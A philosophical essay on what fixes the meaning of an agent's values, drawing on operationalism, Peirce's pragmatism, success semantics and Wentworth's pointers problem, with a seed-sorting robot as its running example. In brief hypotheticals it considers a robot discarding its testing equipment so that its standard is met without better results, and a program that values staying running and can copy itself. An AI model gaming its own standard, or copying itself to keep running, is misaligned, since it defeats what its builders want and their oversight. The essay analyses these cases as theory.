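Whyte's principle takes desires for granted, so by itself it isn't enough to determine what an agent values. The natural companion rule is that a desire is for whatever the agent's actions would bring about if its beliefs were true, but then each rule relies on the other. Whyte tried to escape the circle by starting from basic desires. A basic desire is for the thing that makes the desire go away and also makes the agent more likely to repeat what it did to get that thing. The second condition is needed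 because, as *Whyte on Desire Fulfilment Conditions* observes, a glass of sour milk may well end a desire for food, but nobody who drank one would be eager to do so again.

Someone who wants real cherries but can't tell them from imitations will be just as content with the imitations and as likely to go back for more, so by this rule she wants either kind. Whyte's remedy was to ask what would satisfy her if her senses were better. So even this theory, which started from what agents actually do, relies on abilities they lack to determine what they want.

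### Length by rods and length by light

Laboratory work led Percy Bridgman, a Harvard physicist, to a stricter version of the present-actions view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), he produced pressures nearly a hundred times higher than anyone before him. Every existing gauge broke down at such pressures, so he had to keep devising new ones. This naturally raised the question of what "pressure" meant where no gauge worked.

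Bridgman argued in *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927) that a concept is nothing more than a set of operations. To find the length of a house, one lays a measuring rod along it, marks where the rod ends, moves the rod up to the mark, and counts the repetitions. "Length" means that procedure. A surveyor measuring a large piece of land instead measures one base line with a tape, sights on distant points from its ends, and calculates the other distances from the angles, assuming that light travels in straight lines and obeys Euclid's geometry. Bridgman held that length by rods and length by light are therefore two concepts and strictly ought to have two names. People can use one name because the two procedures have so far given the same numbers wherever anyone could use both. Nobody can measure the distance to a star with a rod, and he thought that saying a star is 100,000 light years away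 is an entirely different kind of statement from saying that a goal post is 100 meters away.

If the same is true of values, a landowner who has always measured with rods, and who wants a longer frontage than her neighbor's, would acquire a second want when she hired a surveyor. She would not notice the second want as long as the two methods agreed. Bridgman warned that more accurate measurements might one day give different results for the two methods, and she would then have to decide which kind of length she had wanted more of than her neighbor.

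Bridgman's rule divides concepts more finely than the tables of actions and outcomes do. For Bridgman, a different method of weighing would create a new concept even if it always agreed with the old one and so never separated jars that the old one grouped together. Peirce's maxim doesn't require a new concept here, because if two procedures would agree in every possible case, choosing between them makes no difference to any result.

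Critics of operationalism usually complain that it multiplies concepts endlessly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Carl Hempel objected that it would break science up into countless kinds of length and temperature, when one of science's aims is a simple and unified account of what we observe. Donald Gillies added that if a method of measurement defines its concept, the method is automatically valid. Any new method would then measure a new quantity instead of measuring the old one better, which makes it hard to explain how one method could improve on another. Bridgman himself later admitted that his most famous sentence went too far when taken out of context.

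People do correct their measures. The English potter Josiah Wedgwood needed to know the temperature of kilns hot enough to vaporize the mercury in a thermometer, so he built a scale based on how much pieces of clay shrank. His conversion to Fahrenheit put his air furnace at 21,877 degrees. The chemist John Frederic Daniell objected that, by Wedgwood's figures, silver melted at about four and a half times the temperature of red heat, yet anyone who worked with silver crucibles knew that they melted soon after they glowed bright red. Getting from red heat to silver's melting point took far too little extra fuel and draught to explain such a jump. Daniell could show this without a better thermometer by using things people could already do, such as stoking a fire and watching silver melt.

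So one of an agent's actions can show that another is a poor guide, and someone who holds that present actions fix meaning can use this to answer Gillies. For example, the robot's scale can reveal that its camera is faulty. But nothing the robot can do now would show that the camera and scale together are a poor guide to whether seeds are alive. Its builders would naturally call soaking a better test of whether seeds are good. On the strict view, though, soaking can't be a better test of what the robot meant by "good", because the camera and scale already tested that perfectly.

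### Broken arms and discarded tools

Suppose a violinist owns an old violin and a modern copy, and can tell them apart only by playing them. She much prefers the old one. Then she breaks an arm. While it is in plaster, she cannot tell the violins apart by herself, so on the strict view she has no preference between them. Her preference returns when the plaster comes off. Her friends, however, would say that she preferred the old violin the whole time.

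One reply is that she can ask a friend to play both. People usually have several ways to mark a difference, so an injury seldom removes a human value entirely, but machines can have far fewer. Suppose the seed robot's camera and scale both broke, and a technician installed a new camera the next day. On the strict view, the robot would have lacked the value overnight, and the technician would be giving it a new one that happened to resemble the old one.

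One might also reply that a repertoire includes sequences, and that "wait six weeks, then play" is one. This lets the violinist's preference keep its meaning, but it is hard to say which sequences to exclude. If she can count on a bone to heal, perhaps the robot can count on its builders to teach it to soak seeds, in which case it could tell live seeds from dead ones even before they taught it.

Agents with different bodies cause another difficulty for the strict view. Suppose the builders want live seeds and set two robots to find them. One robot has a camera and a scale, so it keeps every jar that looks sound, including jars of dead seeds. The other has a gas sensor that responds to both live seeds and mould, so it rejects jars of dead seeds but keeps mouldy ones. The strict view implies that the robots have different goals and that neither makes any mistakes, although we would ordinarily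 say that they share a goal and each makes its own kind of mistake.

This seems wrong, and there is a practical reason to prefer the ordinary description, on which both robots are imperfect detectors of live seeds. Only live seeds pass both robots, so the builders can get exactly what they want by keeping the jars that both accept. The ordinary description explains why combining the robots helps. If we adopt the strict view, on which each robot perfectly detects something else, we can still predict which jars will pass, but we haven't explained why anyone would use these two robots together.

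An agent could also change its goal by getting rid of a tool. Suppose a robot has learned to soak seeds and now assigns a value of 10 to jars of seeds that sprout and 0 to all others. Half the jars that look sound turn out to hold dead seeds. If the robot throws away its soaking equipment, live and dead seeds form one class again, and it loses its preference for live ones. The jars of dead seeds then no longer count as failures, even though no more seeds are alive than before.

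Whether the robot would do this depends on how its designers make it choose. If it judges the plan by what "good" means while it still has the equipment, the plan achieves nothing, because it won't make any more seeds sprout. If it judges by what "good" will mean afterwards, the plan is an easy way to meet the standard without making any more seeds sprout. The first design is clearly better. But under that design, the robot's goal after it has lost the equipment still depends on actions it can no longer take, so the actions available to it at the time no longer fix what "good" means.

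### The weather watchers

In 1994 the British philosopher Galen Strawson imagined the weather watchers, intelligent beings that have never been able to act. They are rooted to the ground, can't move or speak, and have no bodily equipment for doing either. Yet they take a deep interest in the local weather, have beliefs about it, and hope for sun or rain.

Weather watchers, like the powerless bystander, cannot choose to do anything. Suppose one longs for rain and its neighbor longs for sun. When the rain comes, the first is delighted and the second is miserable. Yet if a value means what it contributes to present actions, their values are the same, because neither has any.

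Defenders of a link between desire and action usually answer that a disposition can exist while something blocks it. A glass packed in foam is still fragile, though it won't break if someone drops the box. Ramsey allowed for this when he wrote that a belief may lead to action only in particular circumstances. The violinist still has everything that made her choose the old violin except a working arm, so her preference can survive as a blocked disposition.

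The answer works less well for the weather watchers, because Strawson stipulates that they aren't disposed to act. The glass in the foam is ready to break and the foam prevents it, but no obstacle is keeping the weather watchers from fetching an umbrella, since they never had the machinery to do it. Grant and Phillips-Brown, who hold that agents are disposed to do what they believe will satisfy their desires, accept that their principle doesn't cover creatures like these. A pragmatist could deny that the weather watchers have desires and say that they only have wishes, as Dewey said of people who dreamed of flying before they knew how birds did it. But wishes can have opposite objects too, and the weather watchers' present actions still don't explain why one of them wishes for rain and another for sun.

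Perhaps the weather watchers could mark the difference mentally, by imagining a wet afternoon and then a dry one. Bridgman did count mental operations, at least for mental concepts such as mathematical continuity. His critic Henry Margenau objected that the theory becomes trivial if anything one does in one's head can give a concept meaning, and too narrow if only laboratory procedures can. If imagining counts as an action, the seed robot can already distinguish live seeds from dead ones by consulting the two labels in its world model, and the present-actions view loses the feature that made it testable.

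Blocked dispositions also make it harder to say what an agent can do now. A sensible rule would be that an agent still has an ability if it could act once an obstacle was removed, without gaining any new part or skill. A broken arm is then only an obstacle, whereas the collector who acquired a dredge gained something new. But the program that received permission to write to other machines already knew how to copy itself, so the permission only removed an obstacle. By this rule, the program could make copies from the start, so the meaning of its goal of keeping itself running was unsettled even before the administrator granted the permission.

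### The locked cupboard

Success semantics has a problem even for agents that can act freely. Suppose all the boy's beliefs about the cookies and the cupboard are true, but somebody has locked the cupboard door and he has never thought about locks. He goes to the cupboard and fails to get a cookie. So true beliefs don't guarantee success, although Whyte's principle requires that they do.

Whyte replied that the boy also believes that nothing will get in his way, and that this belief is false. The philosopher Robert Brandom objected in 1994 that such a belief saves the principle only by making it trivial, because it amounts to "if my other beliefs are true, this action will succeed". If that belief and the others are all true, success follows by logic alone. This holds no matter what the other beliefs are about, so we can't use it to work out what they are about. Nanay adds that people needn't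 have the extra belief. The boy wouldn't go to the cupboard if he thought it was locked, but it doesn't follow that he has an opinion about locks, and people often try things that they aren't sure will work.

González de Prado Salas thinks that the charge of triviality is too quick, because comparing actions can still tell us something. Someone who believes that the water in a pot is boiling might cook pasta in it, which will fail if the pasta is rotten, or use it to set the 100°C mark on a thermometer, which will fail if the water is very salty. Each condition spoils only one of the actions, so neither is part of her belief. But very low air pressure would spoil both, because the water would boil at a much lower temperature. To show that her belief isn't partly about air pressure, one must find a third action that low pressure doesn't affect, and there may always be another obstacle common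 to all the actions found so far. Young children and animals would soon run out of actions. Even an adult of the eleventh century, who had beliefs about chairs, would hardly have had any plans for using them without gravity.

Nanay gives up the claim to cover all beliefs and returns to something closer to Ramsey's chicken. His version applies only to the mental states that directly guide a movement. To pick up an apple, a person has to represent where it is, how big it is and roughly how heavy it is. Such a representation doesn't guarantee success, since the apple might explode. It only has to make success more likely:

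P(success | representation correct) > P(success | representation incorrect),

whatever else is going on in the person's mind. In a footnote Nanay adds that the comparison may need to assume that the person performs the action, because otherwise a paralyzed person's representations would make no difference to success. That is the reply about blocked dispositions again.

He argues that these states aren't beliefs. In a demonstration at science museums, visitors put on goggles that shift everything they see to the left, then throw a ball at a basket. They miss to the left at first, but learn to hit it after several tries. When they take the goggles off, they miss again until they relearn the old throw. While they relearn it, the basket looks to be where it is and they believe it is there, and only the state that guides the throw changes.

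This version avoids both the locked cupboard and the influence of mistaken beliefs, but it may not pick out a definite content even for very simple states. González de Prado Salas imagines a frog that shoots its tongue at a target. The frog is more likely to succeed if the target is where it aims, but also if the target is anywhere in the Northern Hemisphere rather than the Southern, assuming the frog is in the Northern too. The condition that helps most would also include the absence of gusts of wind and falling leaves, which we wouldn't ordinarily take the frog to represent. In the thesis *Success Semantics* (Shojaeenejad, 2017), Shojaeenejad is more hopeful and uses Nanay's appeal to probability to defend Whyte's larger theory. The defense starts with simple desires whose content doesn't depend on any other mental state and builds up to complicated ones in stages.

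Even if Nanay's restricted theory is right, it explains little about values. He accepts that the state guiding a slap at Cary Grant is the same as the one guiding a slap at Archibald Leach, because they were the same man and the hand moves in the same way. Presumably it would also be the same for an identical twin standing in the same spot. The state represents where a face is, but not why the slapper chose that face. Similarly, the theory might explain what the seed robot represents when it closes its gripper on a jar, but not what the robot wants the jar for.

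### When present actions are enough

The present-actions standard works best for agents that have few abilities and no prospect of more. A frog will snap at a lead pellet as readily as at a fly, so a biologist can predict its behavior by saying that it goes after small dark moving things, without deciding whether it "really" wants flies. The standard also works for a thermostat as simple as Dennett's, before anyone adds vision and a knowledge of geography.

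What an agent can do now is also the right standard for checking what a more complicated machine will do with the equipment it has. A buyer who hears that the seed robot keeps "good" seeds should know that, for this robot, "good" includes dead seeds that look sound. An idealized account of the robot's goal might hide that. But the buyer needs another standard to call this a defect, because nothing is wrong when judged by what the robot does now.

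The standard is least useful to someone about to teach the robot to soak seeds, because it can't help them decide how to divide the old value between live and dead seeds.

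## Fixing meaning by what an idealized agent could do

Someone about to teach the robot to soak seeds could ask what it would do if it already had that ability and every other ability relevant to seeds. On this view, the reference repertoire belongs to an idealized version of the agent, and a value means whatever it would contribute to that version's actions. Gaining an ability therefore never changes what the real agent's values mean, but only reveals more of that meaning.

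This standard gets several cases right that the present-actions standard gets wrong. The violinist with her arm in plaster still prefers the old violin, because she would choose it if she could play. A robot that throws away its soaking equipment keeps its old goal, because the ideal repertoire still includes soaking. The standard also covers the Roman plumber. If he would have ignored isotopes even with the means to sort them, he was indifferent to them all along.

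All these verdicts depend on there being a fact about what an agent would do with abilities it lacks. Late in life, Peirce came to believe in similar facts, and this changed his view of the diamond in the cotton.

### Peirce's second thoughts about the diamond

In 1878 Peirce thought it would not be false to call the untouched diamond soft. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he became a realist about possibilities around 1896 or 1897. From then on he held that how a thing would behave if tested is a fact about it, whether or not anyone tests it. He called the opposite view nominalism and accused his younger self of holding it.

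The change shows in his move from "will" to "would". On the early view, part of what "this is vinegar" means is that if someone dips litmus paper into the stuff, the paper *will* turn red. On the later view, it means in part that the paper *would* turn red if someone dipped it, which can be true even of vinegar that nobody ever tests.

Peirce returned to the diamond in "Issues of Pragmaticism" (1905). He had earlier treated its hardness as merely a question of what to call it, but he now found an "abominable falsehood" in the word "merely", because to name a thing is to classify it, and classifications can be true or false. The question, he wrote, is whether it would have been wise to attempt anything whose success depended on the diamond resisting a scratch. For example, someone who planned to cut glass with it would have been right to rely on it.

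On an email list for Peirce scholars in 2014, Phyllis Chiasson wondered whether Peirce had only explained himself better, rather than changed his mind. Peirce himself was unsure. In the 1905 article he says he had either glossed over the point for a popular audience or wavered. But another remark from 1905, which Gary Richmond quoted in reply to Chiasson, is hard to read as a clarification. Peirce admits there that he "went too far in the direction of nominalism", and says that experiment will prove the diamond is hard.

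Presumably he meant experiments on other diamonds, because nobody can test one that has burned. The diamond is an easy case because we have scratched plenty of stones like it and know what it would have done. We also know what the violinist would do with a healed arm, because we have seen her choose before. For a robot that has never soaked a seed, the nearest comparison is an identical robot that somebody has taught to soak them, but what that robot does with the results depends on how its builders taught it.

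### Whether "circumstances" include abilities

Peirce restated his maxim at the start of the same article, defining the meaning of a symbol as all the general kinds of rational conduct that would follow from accepting it, "conditionally upon all the possible different circumstances and desires". This is one of the most sweeping of the sixty-one versions that Schmidt (2020) collects in *Peirce's Maxim of Pragmatism*.

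The list doesn't include abilities, unless they count as circumstances. A dredge on a boat's deck seems to be part of the collector's circumstances, but a trained palate or a new eye seems to be part of the person. The diamond example doesn't settle this, because people in 1878 could already open a cushion and press a file against a stone. Peirce's revision clearly covers tests that nobody performs, but may not cover those that nobody is able to perform.

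His other versions support different readings. In 1903 he included conduct in any conceivable circumstances, expressly even those we can't foresee. In 1907 he added that the relevant effects are those with practical bearings "especially in modifying habits or as implying capacities", and said he had inserted those words only for clarity. But these could be the capacities of the object, such as the diamond's capacity to resist a file, rather than those of the person thinking about it. In 1908 he described conduct guided by reflection carried to its limit, which idealizes how well an agent thinks but not what it can do.

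Schmidt argues that the maxim ultimately turns a concept into advice of the form "if you intend result *R* under conditions *C*, perform act *A*." Many other scholars take it to produce predictions of the form "if someone performed *A* under *C*, *R* would occur." Schmidt considers this reading incomplete but not wrong. Predictions are more useful for the idealized view because they can be true even when nobody is able to do *A*, whereas advice to do *A* is no use to an agent that can't.

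We can find out what a belief means by varying all the agent's desires and seeing how the belief changes its conduct each time. A value is itself one of those desires, so to find out what it means, we have to hold it fixed while varying the rest. This requires some way to identify the value before we know what it means.

The best reason to read "circumstances" generously is that people are poor judges of which abilities are possible. In 1835 the French philosopher Auguste Comte wrote that nobody would ever be able to study the chemistry of the stars. About twenty-five years later, Gustav Kirchhoff and Robert Bunsen showed how to identify elements by the lines in their light, and Kirchhoff found sodium in the sun. Peirce had this surprise in mind when he wrote about the stars in 1878. If he had counted only the tests that well-informed people expected, "there is sodium in that star" would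 have meant nothing in 1835. On the idealized view it had meaning, because a spectroscope would have shown sodium's lines then too.

Peirce set an outer limit on what is possible. In a 1905 manuscript, which Schmidt includes, he writes that the possible is what can become actual, and that a possibility that could not become actual would be absurd. An ability that no agent could ever have would therefore not count.

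### Real and imitation cherries

Jamie Whyte idealized the agent in a more limited way in *The Normal Rewards of Success* (1991). On his account, a basic desire is for whatever makes the desire go away and makes the agent more likely to repeat what it did. He saw that this rule wrongly implies that a woman fooled by imitation cherries wants them as much as real ones. The rule also fails if somebody slips real cherries into her handbag while she isn't looking, because she has what she wanted but her desire persists.

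Whyte's solution was to consider only normal conditions, which are surprisingly hard to define. He could not say that conditions are normal when the thing that satisfies a desire is the thing desired, since that was what he was trying to explain. Nor could he equate normal conditions with usual ones, because in a town where every stall sells imitations, being fooled is usual. He settled on a third clause. A basic desire is for an outcome *O* if:

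1. *O* would make the desire go away;
2. *O* would make the agent more likely to repeat what led to it; and
3. both of these would remain true however much the agent's perception improved.

With sharper senses, the woman would notice the cherries in her bag, and imitations would disappoint her. So she wants cherries, and real ones.

The third clause doesn't help with desires about things the agent will never witness. *Whyte on Desire Fulfilment Conditions* mentions the desire to be cremated and the desire that one's distant descendants prosper. Better eyesight would make no difference, because the agent will be dead by the time these desires are fulfilled. Whyte's indirect proposal was that basic desires fix the content of the beliefs they combine with, and that those beliefs then fix the content of the other desires.

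*Whyte on Desire Fulfilment Conditions* objects that the second step can't begin. By Whyte's own principle, the content of a belief is the condition that guarantees success for every desire it might combine with. Suppose a man's belief that a certain lawyer is honest influences both where he banks and whom he trusts with his funeral instructions. To work out the belief's content, one would already need to know what he wants done with his body. Many human values concern things that happen out of sight or after death, so this gap is serious.

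### When better senses change the desire

Anandi Hattiangadi objected in 2007 that the third clause is circular, because we have to assume something about what a person wants before we can decide what counts as an improvement in their perception.

A good answer to the charge as she put it is that perception improves when the agent becomes able to respond differently to more differences in the world. Such an improvement splits some classes and merges none. We can check this without knowing anything about the agent's desires.

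The account becomes circular again when we ask which improvements to the woman's abilities matter. If every improvement in her ability to tell things apart counts, we have to consider what she would do if she could perceive subatomic particles, which surely has no bearing on what she wants from a bowl of fruit. The relevant improvements are the ones that would let her notice whether there are cherries in her bag and whether they are real. We pick these out because we already know that she wants real cherries.

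Improving a person's abilities can also change what she wants. The woman now enjoys cherries across a wide range of acidity. If her palate became much finer, she might enjoy only those within a narrow band. The third clause implies that she wanted only those cherries all along, but a more natural description is that her new palate gave her a new, fussier desire.

Something similar can happen with music. Peirce compared a belief expressed in different words to a tune played in different keys. But some people with absolute pitch, who can name a note without hearing another for comparison, find that a familiar piece sounds wrong in a new key. Suppose a woman loves a song, but if she acquired absolute pitch, she would come to dislike it in every key except E flat. It would be odd to conclude that she had only ever loved it in E flat.

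Taken strictly, the clause could even imply that a person wants nothing. If one improvement would make the cherry lover insist on sharp cherries and another would make her insist on sweet ones, no cherry would satisfy her under both.

What would happen if we tested a thing is a bad guide to how the thing is now if the test changes it. The philosopher C. B. Martin illustrated this problem in 1994 with a dead electric wire attached to a device that makes the wire live whenever a conductor touches it. Current would flow if someone touched the wire, yet the untouched wire isn't live. Peirce's diamond doesn't have this problem, because pressing on a diamond doesn't make it hard, but giving a person a new sense is much more like touching Martin's wire.

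It may be better to stop treating the desire for *real* cherries as basic. A craving for a certain taste is satisfied by that taste, whatever produced it, so the imitations are not a counterexample. Someone who wants real cherries has further beliefs, for instance that real ones are healthier. Shojaeenejad takes this kind of approach, starting from simpler desires. It may well save the theory of desire, but it drops the idealized senses, so it no longer supports an idealized standard for values.

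### More differences than a value can rank

To anticipate every ability a real agent might gain, the idealized agent must have a great many abilities, and each may split classes. An agent that could run every possible test would put nearly every jar of seeds in its own class, just as a model that must be right about every policy and every function has to be perfect. Even twenty independent yes-or-no tests would divide the sound-looking jars into 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 kinds.

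All the robot's old utility function implies about these kinds is that their average is 10. If *p*ᵢ is the share of sound-looking jars that are of kind *i*, then

Σ *p*ᵢ*u*ᵢ = 10.

When soaking was the only new test, one equation had to determine two numbers. Now one equation has to determine more than a million.

If the agent were a person with a settled concern, she would be indifferent to most of these distinctions. For example, we know what a farmer does with seeds, so we can confidently say that if she wants seeds that will grow, she doesn't care about the exact position of each seed in the jar. The robot has no settled concern that would tell us what it is indifferent to. We can't say what it would do if it had all twenty tests until somebody decides how the test results will affect its utilities, and every way of deciding produces a different idealized robot.

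Strawson's weather watchers, beings that can't act, show how easy it is to assume the meaning we are trying to explain. If we gave legs to one that longs for rain, it would walk toward the clouds only if we connected the legs so that its longing moved it toward what it longs for. With the opposite wiring, it would walk toward the sun. We therefore have to know what it longs for before we can choose the right wiring.

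The idealized standard is much better at showing which differences an agent *could* care about than which ones it does.

### Abilities that exclude one another

The phrase "every relevant ability" also presupposes that one agent could have them all, which is false if having one ability rules out having another. Actions that can't be performed together don't raise this problem. The chemist with a single drop of liquid can use acid or a flame but not both, yet she has both abilities.

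Garrabrant proved that no agent can both observe and control the same property. For example, one idealized agent could make its choices depend on whether a certain jar will contain live seeds at noon tomorrow, and another could control whether it does, but no agent could do both.

This matters because people can feel differently about discovering an outcome and choosing it, so the two agents can reveal different values. A couple may hope for a girl and still refuse an offer to choose the sex of their baby. If we idealize their power to find out, they seem to prefer a girl. If we idealize their power to decide, they may show no preference, or show that they mainly value leaving the matter to chance. Idealization alone gives no reason to favor either version.

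Promises are another example. An agent benefits from being able to make a promise it can't break, because other people will rely on it. It also benefits from being able to change its mind whatever it has promised. No agent can have both abilities, and an agent with one might treat the same offer very differently from an agent with the other.

One response is to use several ideal repertoires at once. If they apply to the same list of states, we can combine their classes by counting two states as equivalent exactly when they are equivalent under every repertoire. The result is an equivalence relation that separates two states whenever any of the repertoires does.

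Combining the rankings is harder. We could say that the agent prefers *X* to *Y* only if all its idealized versions do. Where they disagree, the agent neither has a preference nor is indifferent. This may be true of many agents, but it abandons von Neumann and Morgenstern's first condition, that an agent can compare any two lotteries. It also means that the idealized versions, which were meant to settle what the agent values, can leave some of its values unsettled.

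### The aeroplane that could have been a house

Mark Wilson raised a problem about the order in which speakers encounter things in *Predicate Meets Property* (1982). He imagined islanders who have never seen an aeroplane. If they first see one flying overhead, they call it a bird. If it comes down unseen in the jungle and they later find the crew living inside, they call it a house. In both cases they think they are using the word as they always have. Yet before the aeroplane arrived, their use of "bird" and "house" was the same in both stories.

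Even once the islanders had met everything, what their word "bird" applied to would depend on the order in which they had met things. An agent's values can likewise depend on the order in which it gains actions. This order doesn't affect its final classes, because the agent ends up with the same set of actions either way. But it may settle its values along the way, and what it settles early can constrain what it settles later.

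Suppose the robot will get both a germination test and a protein test. Sound-looking jars come in four equally common kinds. Whenever the robot's first new test splits the old class, the builders take the welcome result to be what "good" had meant, and they see no reason to reopen the question when the second test arrives. Both histories keep the old average of 10:

| Kind of jar | Germination test first | Protein test first |
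|---|---|---|
| Live, high in protein | 20 | 20 |
| Live, low in protein | 20 | 0 |
| Dead, high in protein | 0 | 20 |
| Dead, low in protein | 0 | 0 |

In both cases, the robot starts with the same value and ends with the same abilities, but it ranks the two middle kinds in opposite orders. An observer who knew only the starting value and the final abilities could not tell which ranking was already implicit in the original value.

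The order in which an agent acquires its abilities still matters even if, as a defender of the idealized standard could propose, the ideal agent has them all from the beginning, because acquiring everything at once is a third history. Islanders who learned on the same day that the thing flies and that people live in it might call it a bird, call it a house, or invent a new word. Builders who received both tests together might average them, or insist on jars that pass both. It isn't clear why the builders' choice would be a better guide to what "good" meant all along than the choices in the table.

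### Three ways to limit the ideal

Since "every ability" is too many, a defender has to say which ones count.

The simplest limit is physical possibility. An ability counts if the laws of nature allow some agent to have it. This fits Peirce's remark that the possible is what can become actual, and it doesn't require us to know what the agent cares about. It also preserves his verdict on the wine. If no physically possible instrument could distinguish the wine from blood, the two churches have no real disagreement.

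But it assumes that the laws of physics, including undiscovered ones, determine what people's values mean. Some galaxies are so far away, and receding so fast, that no signal we send now could reach them. If meaning requires a difference that our actions could reveal or bring about, the hope that nobody is suffering there now is meaningless. Physical possibility therefore excludes some differences that people care about. It also barely reduces the million kinds of jar, so it keeps a vast number of differences that people don't care about.

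Another proposal counts only abilities that would leave the agent's concerns as they are. This excludes the palate that makes the cherry lover fussy, and would exclude absolute pitch for the woman who loves the song. But it assumes there is already a fact about the agent's concerns, definite enough to tell whether they have changed, and the ideal was supposed to supply that fact.

One could try to avoid the circle by giving the agent the new ability, preventing its use, and checking that the agent still makes all its old choices. A robot that passes this test has at least kept its old preference for sound-looking jars over mouldy ones. But it could pass with any values for live and dead seeds that average 10, whether it had become indifferent between them or strongly preferred one kind. The cherry lover would probably pass too if a heavy cold kept her from using her finer palate. The test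 can detect the loss of an old preference, but not the gain of a new one among things the agent previously couldn't tell apart.

The most promising limit is to count only the abilities that the agent would endorse. The cherry lover would pay for a way to tell real cherries from imitations, but not for the ability to perceive subatomic particles. This limit singles out the right improvements, and it should appeal to a pragmatist because it relies on the cherry lover's present ability to pay.

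For an agent with a utility function, endorsement has an exact form. Suppose the robot must choose between a sound-looking jar and another jar worth 9 for certain, and four in five sound-looking jars are alive. If it gives 12.5 to live seeds and 0 to dead ones, the sound-looking jar is worth 10 on average, so without soaking it takes that jar. If it can soak a few seeds first, it keeps the jar when they are alive and switches when they are dead, and expects

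0.8 × 12.5 + 0.2 × 9 = 11.8.

The ability to soak is therefore worth 1.8 to it in this choice. A robot that values both kinds at 10 would keep the jar whatever the test showed, so the ability is worth nothing to that robot.

Endorsement requires the agent to think about the ability in advance, which nobody in 1835 could have done with the spectroscope. Relying on it also means assuming that refusing an ability shows indifference, but a man might refuse a test that could show the diamond in his wife's ring to be synthetic because he cares about the answer. And the agent's opinion may change once it has the ability. A musician could turn down absolute pitch today, yet be glad of it a year after acquiring it, so someone has to decide which opinion counts.

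For the seed robot, endorsement gives a clear answer that its builders would dislike. Its utility function assigns 10 to every jar that looks sound, so the robot places no value on being able to soak seeds, and "good" still includes dead seeds. The builders would value the test because they want seeds that will sprout.

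## Fixing meaning by what people can do

If a machine got its goals from people, the reference repertoire could be what those people can do. The seed robot's builders wanted seeds that would grow, and they could always plant a few to check. If their abilities are the reference, "good seeds" keeps the meaning it has in their practice, whatever the robot can do. A robot that can only look at seeds and weigh them is then a poor instrument for finding seeds that grow.

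This standard avoids several earlier problems. Learning to soak seeds doesn't change the robot's goal, because its builders could already tell live seeds from dead ones by planting them. The robot with a camera and the robot with a gas sensor share a goal but make different mistakes. A robot that throws away its soaking equipment gains nothing, because its builders can still test the seeds by planting them.

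The standard may also help the program interpret its goal of keeping itself running. Administrators routinely restore a service from backup onto another machine and then say it is running again. If the goal came from people who talk this way, a copy running on another machine counts as success.

### The pointers problem

Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, explains why an artificial agent can't simply use its own categories to define what people want. People mostly value things, such as trees or other people's happiness, that they infer from what they see and hear. Statisticians call these *latent variables*, meaning variables that help explain the data but aren't directly observed. Someone who appears to be smiling in a photograph, for example, may be grimacing. People want others to be happy, which is different from wanting to believe that they are.

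Suppose an AI tries to learn someone's values by showing her pictures of possible worlds and asking her to rank them. In some worlds, a mass killing is taking place in a country that rarely makes the news. She ranks a world low if a picture happens to show the graves, but usually she sees no sign of them. The AI may conclude that she minds only mass killings that get into the news.

To do better, the AI has to work out what in the world her idea of happiness corresponds to, if anything. This is the pointers problem, and Wentworth thinks it puts the AI in a dilemma. If the AI plans with her model of the world, it inherits her mistakes, but if it plans with a better model, the things she values may not appear in it, as when she wants the ghosts of her ancestors to be happy. The problem is much like de Blanc's ontological crisis, except that the two models belong to two agents instead of one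 agent at two times.

The dilemma supports a human standard, because her values are defined only in terms of her own model. But it doesn't settle which human actions count, and it is awkward for a pragmatist. Wentworth values the happiness of people he will never meet or affect, so nothing he does can show how much he values it. De Font-Reaulx similarly argues in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* that people care about much more than their actions can show, so an AI has to predict the rest from a limited sample.

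A pragmatist can partly answer this by considering what people can do together. Wentworth can't cheer up a stranger in Mumbai, but the stranger's neighbors can, and they can also tell when she is miserable. Human practice therefore gives "she is happy" a meaning, though it doesn't show how much Wentworth cares about the stranger's happiness.

What people can do doesn't settle the meaning of values based on a belief in ghosts. In *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, a reply to Wentworth, Demski (2021) imagines people who justify honesty, diligence and not murdering relatives by saying that these please their ancestors' ghosts. If they learned that there are no ghosts, they might keep the rules anyway, drop them and keep only pleasures such as dancing, or try to work out which rules they would have adopted without the ghosts. Their past practice doesn't tell them which to do,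 so an agent that takes its meanings from them would be uncertain too.

### Concepts that translate between agents

Five years later, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) offered a partial solution in *Natural Latents*. They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observations, *X*₁ and *X*₂, but may explain them with different latent variables. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that her variable is a function of Bob's, so that anyone who knew the value of his could work out hers.

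They assume that each agent's variable Λ fully explains why the two observations are related. Once someone knows Λ, learning *X*₁ gives no further information about *X*₂:

P(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = P(*X*₁ | Λ) P(*X*₂ | Λ).

Alice then has her guarantee exactly when either observation alone would be enough to work out the value of her variable:

Λ = *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂).

A variable that meets both conditions is a *natural latent*. The guarantee holds because Bob's variable must contain all the information that the two observations share, including the value of Alice's variable. The second condition is necessary because Bob could use *X*₁ or *X*₂ as his variable, so Alice's must be a function of each. The theorem also has an approximate version, which covers cases like the temperature of a gas. Any fairly large portion of the gas reveals the temperature almost exactly, and once we know the temperature,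 the details of one portion reveal almost nothing about a distant one.

Whether seeds are alive can work the same way. Suppose the seeds in a jar are either all live or all dead, and the builders sow two large trays from the jar. Either tray will show whether the seeds are alive. Once the builders know that they are, counting the seedlings in one tray doesn't help predict the count in the other. If the robot's model fully explains why the trays agree, it must contain enough information to recover "alive", whatever variables it uses.

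For such concepts, the AI can use its own model without losing track of what people value. But this guarantee depends on what people observe. If builders only photographed their jars, the robot's model would have no trays to explain, so the theorem doesn't determine which human actions to count either.

It is also unclear how many human values the theorem covers. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) points out that work on natural latents repeatedly uses gases, dogs, biased coins and trees as examples, and very rarely discusses concepts such as friendship or goodness. One commenter doubts that even "chair" is a natural concept, because what chairs have in common is that one person can sit on them. "Good seed" is probably more like "chair" than like "temperature", since wheat has to sprout to be good for a farmer but not for a baker.

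### Unaided people, people with their tools, and people with the agent's tools

"What people can do" could mean what they can do unaided, with the tools they had when they set the goal, or with any tool the agent could give them.

Human hands and senses change very little over the centuries, so a standard based on what unaided people can do would be stable. But it would leave out much of what people now mean. A buyer who asks for safe grain wants it to be free of aflatoxin, a mould poison that can cause liver cancer years later. Laboratories can measure aflatoxin in amounts that nobody could see or taste.

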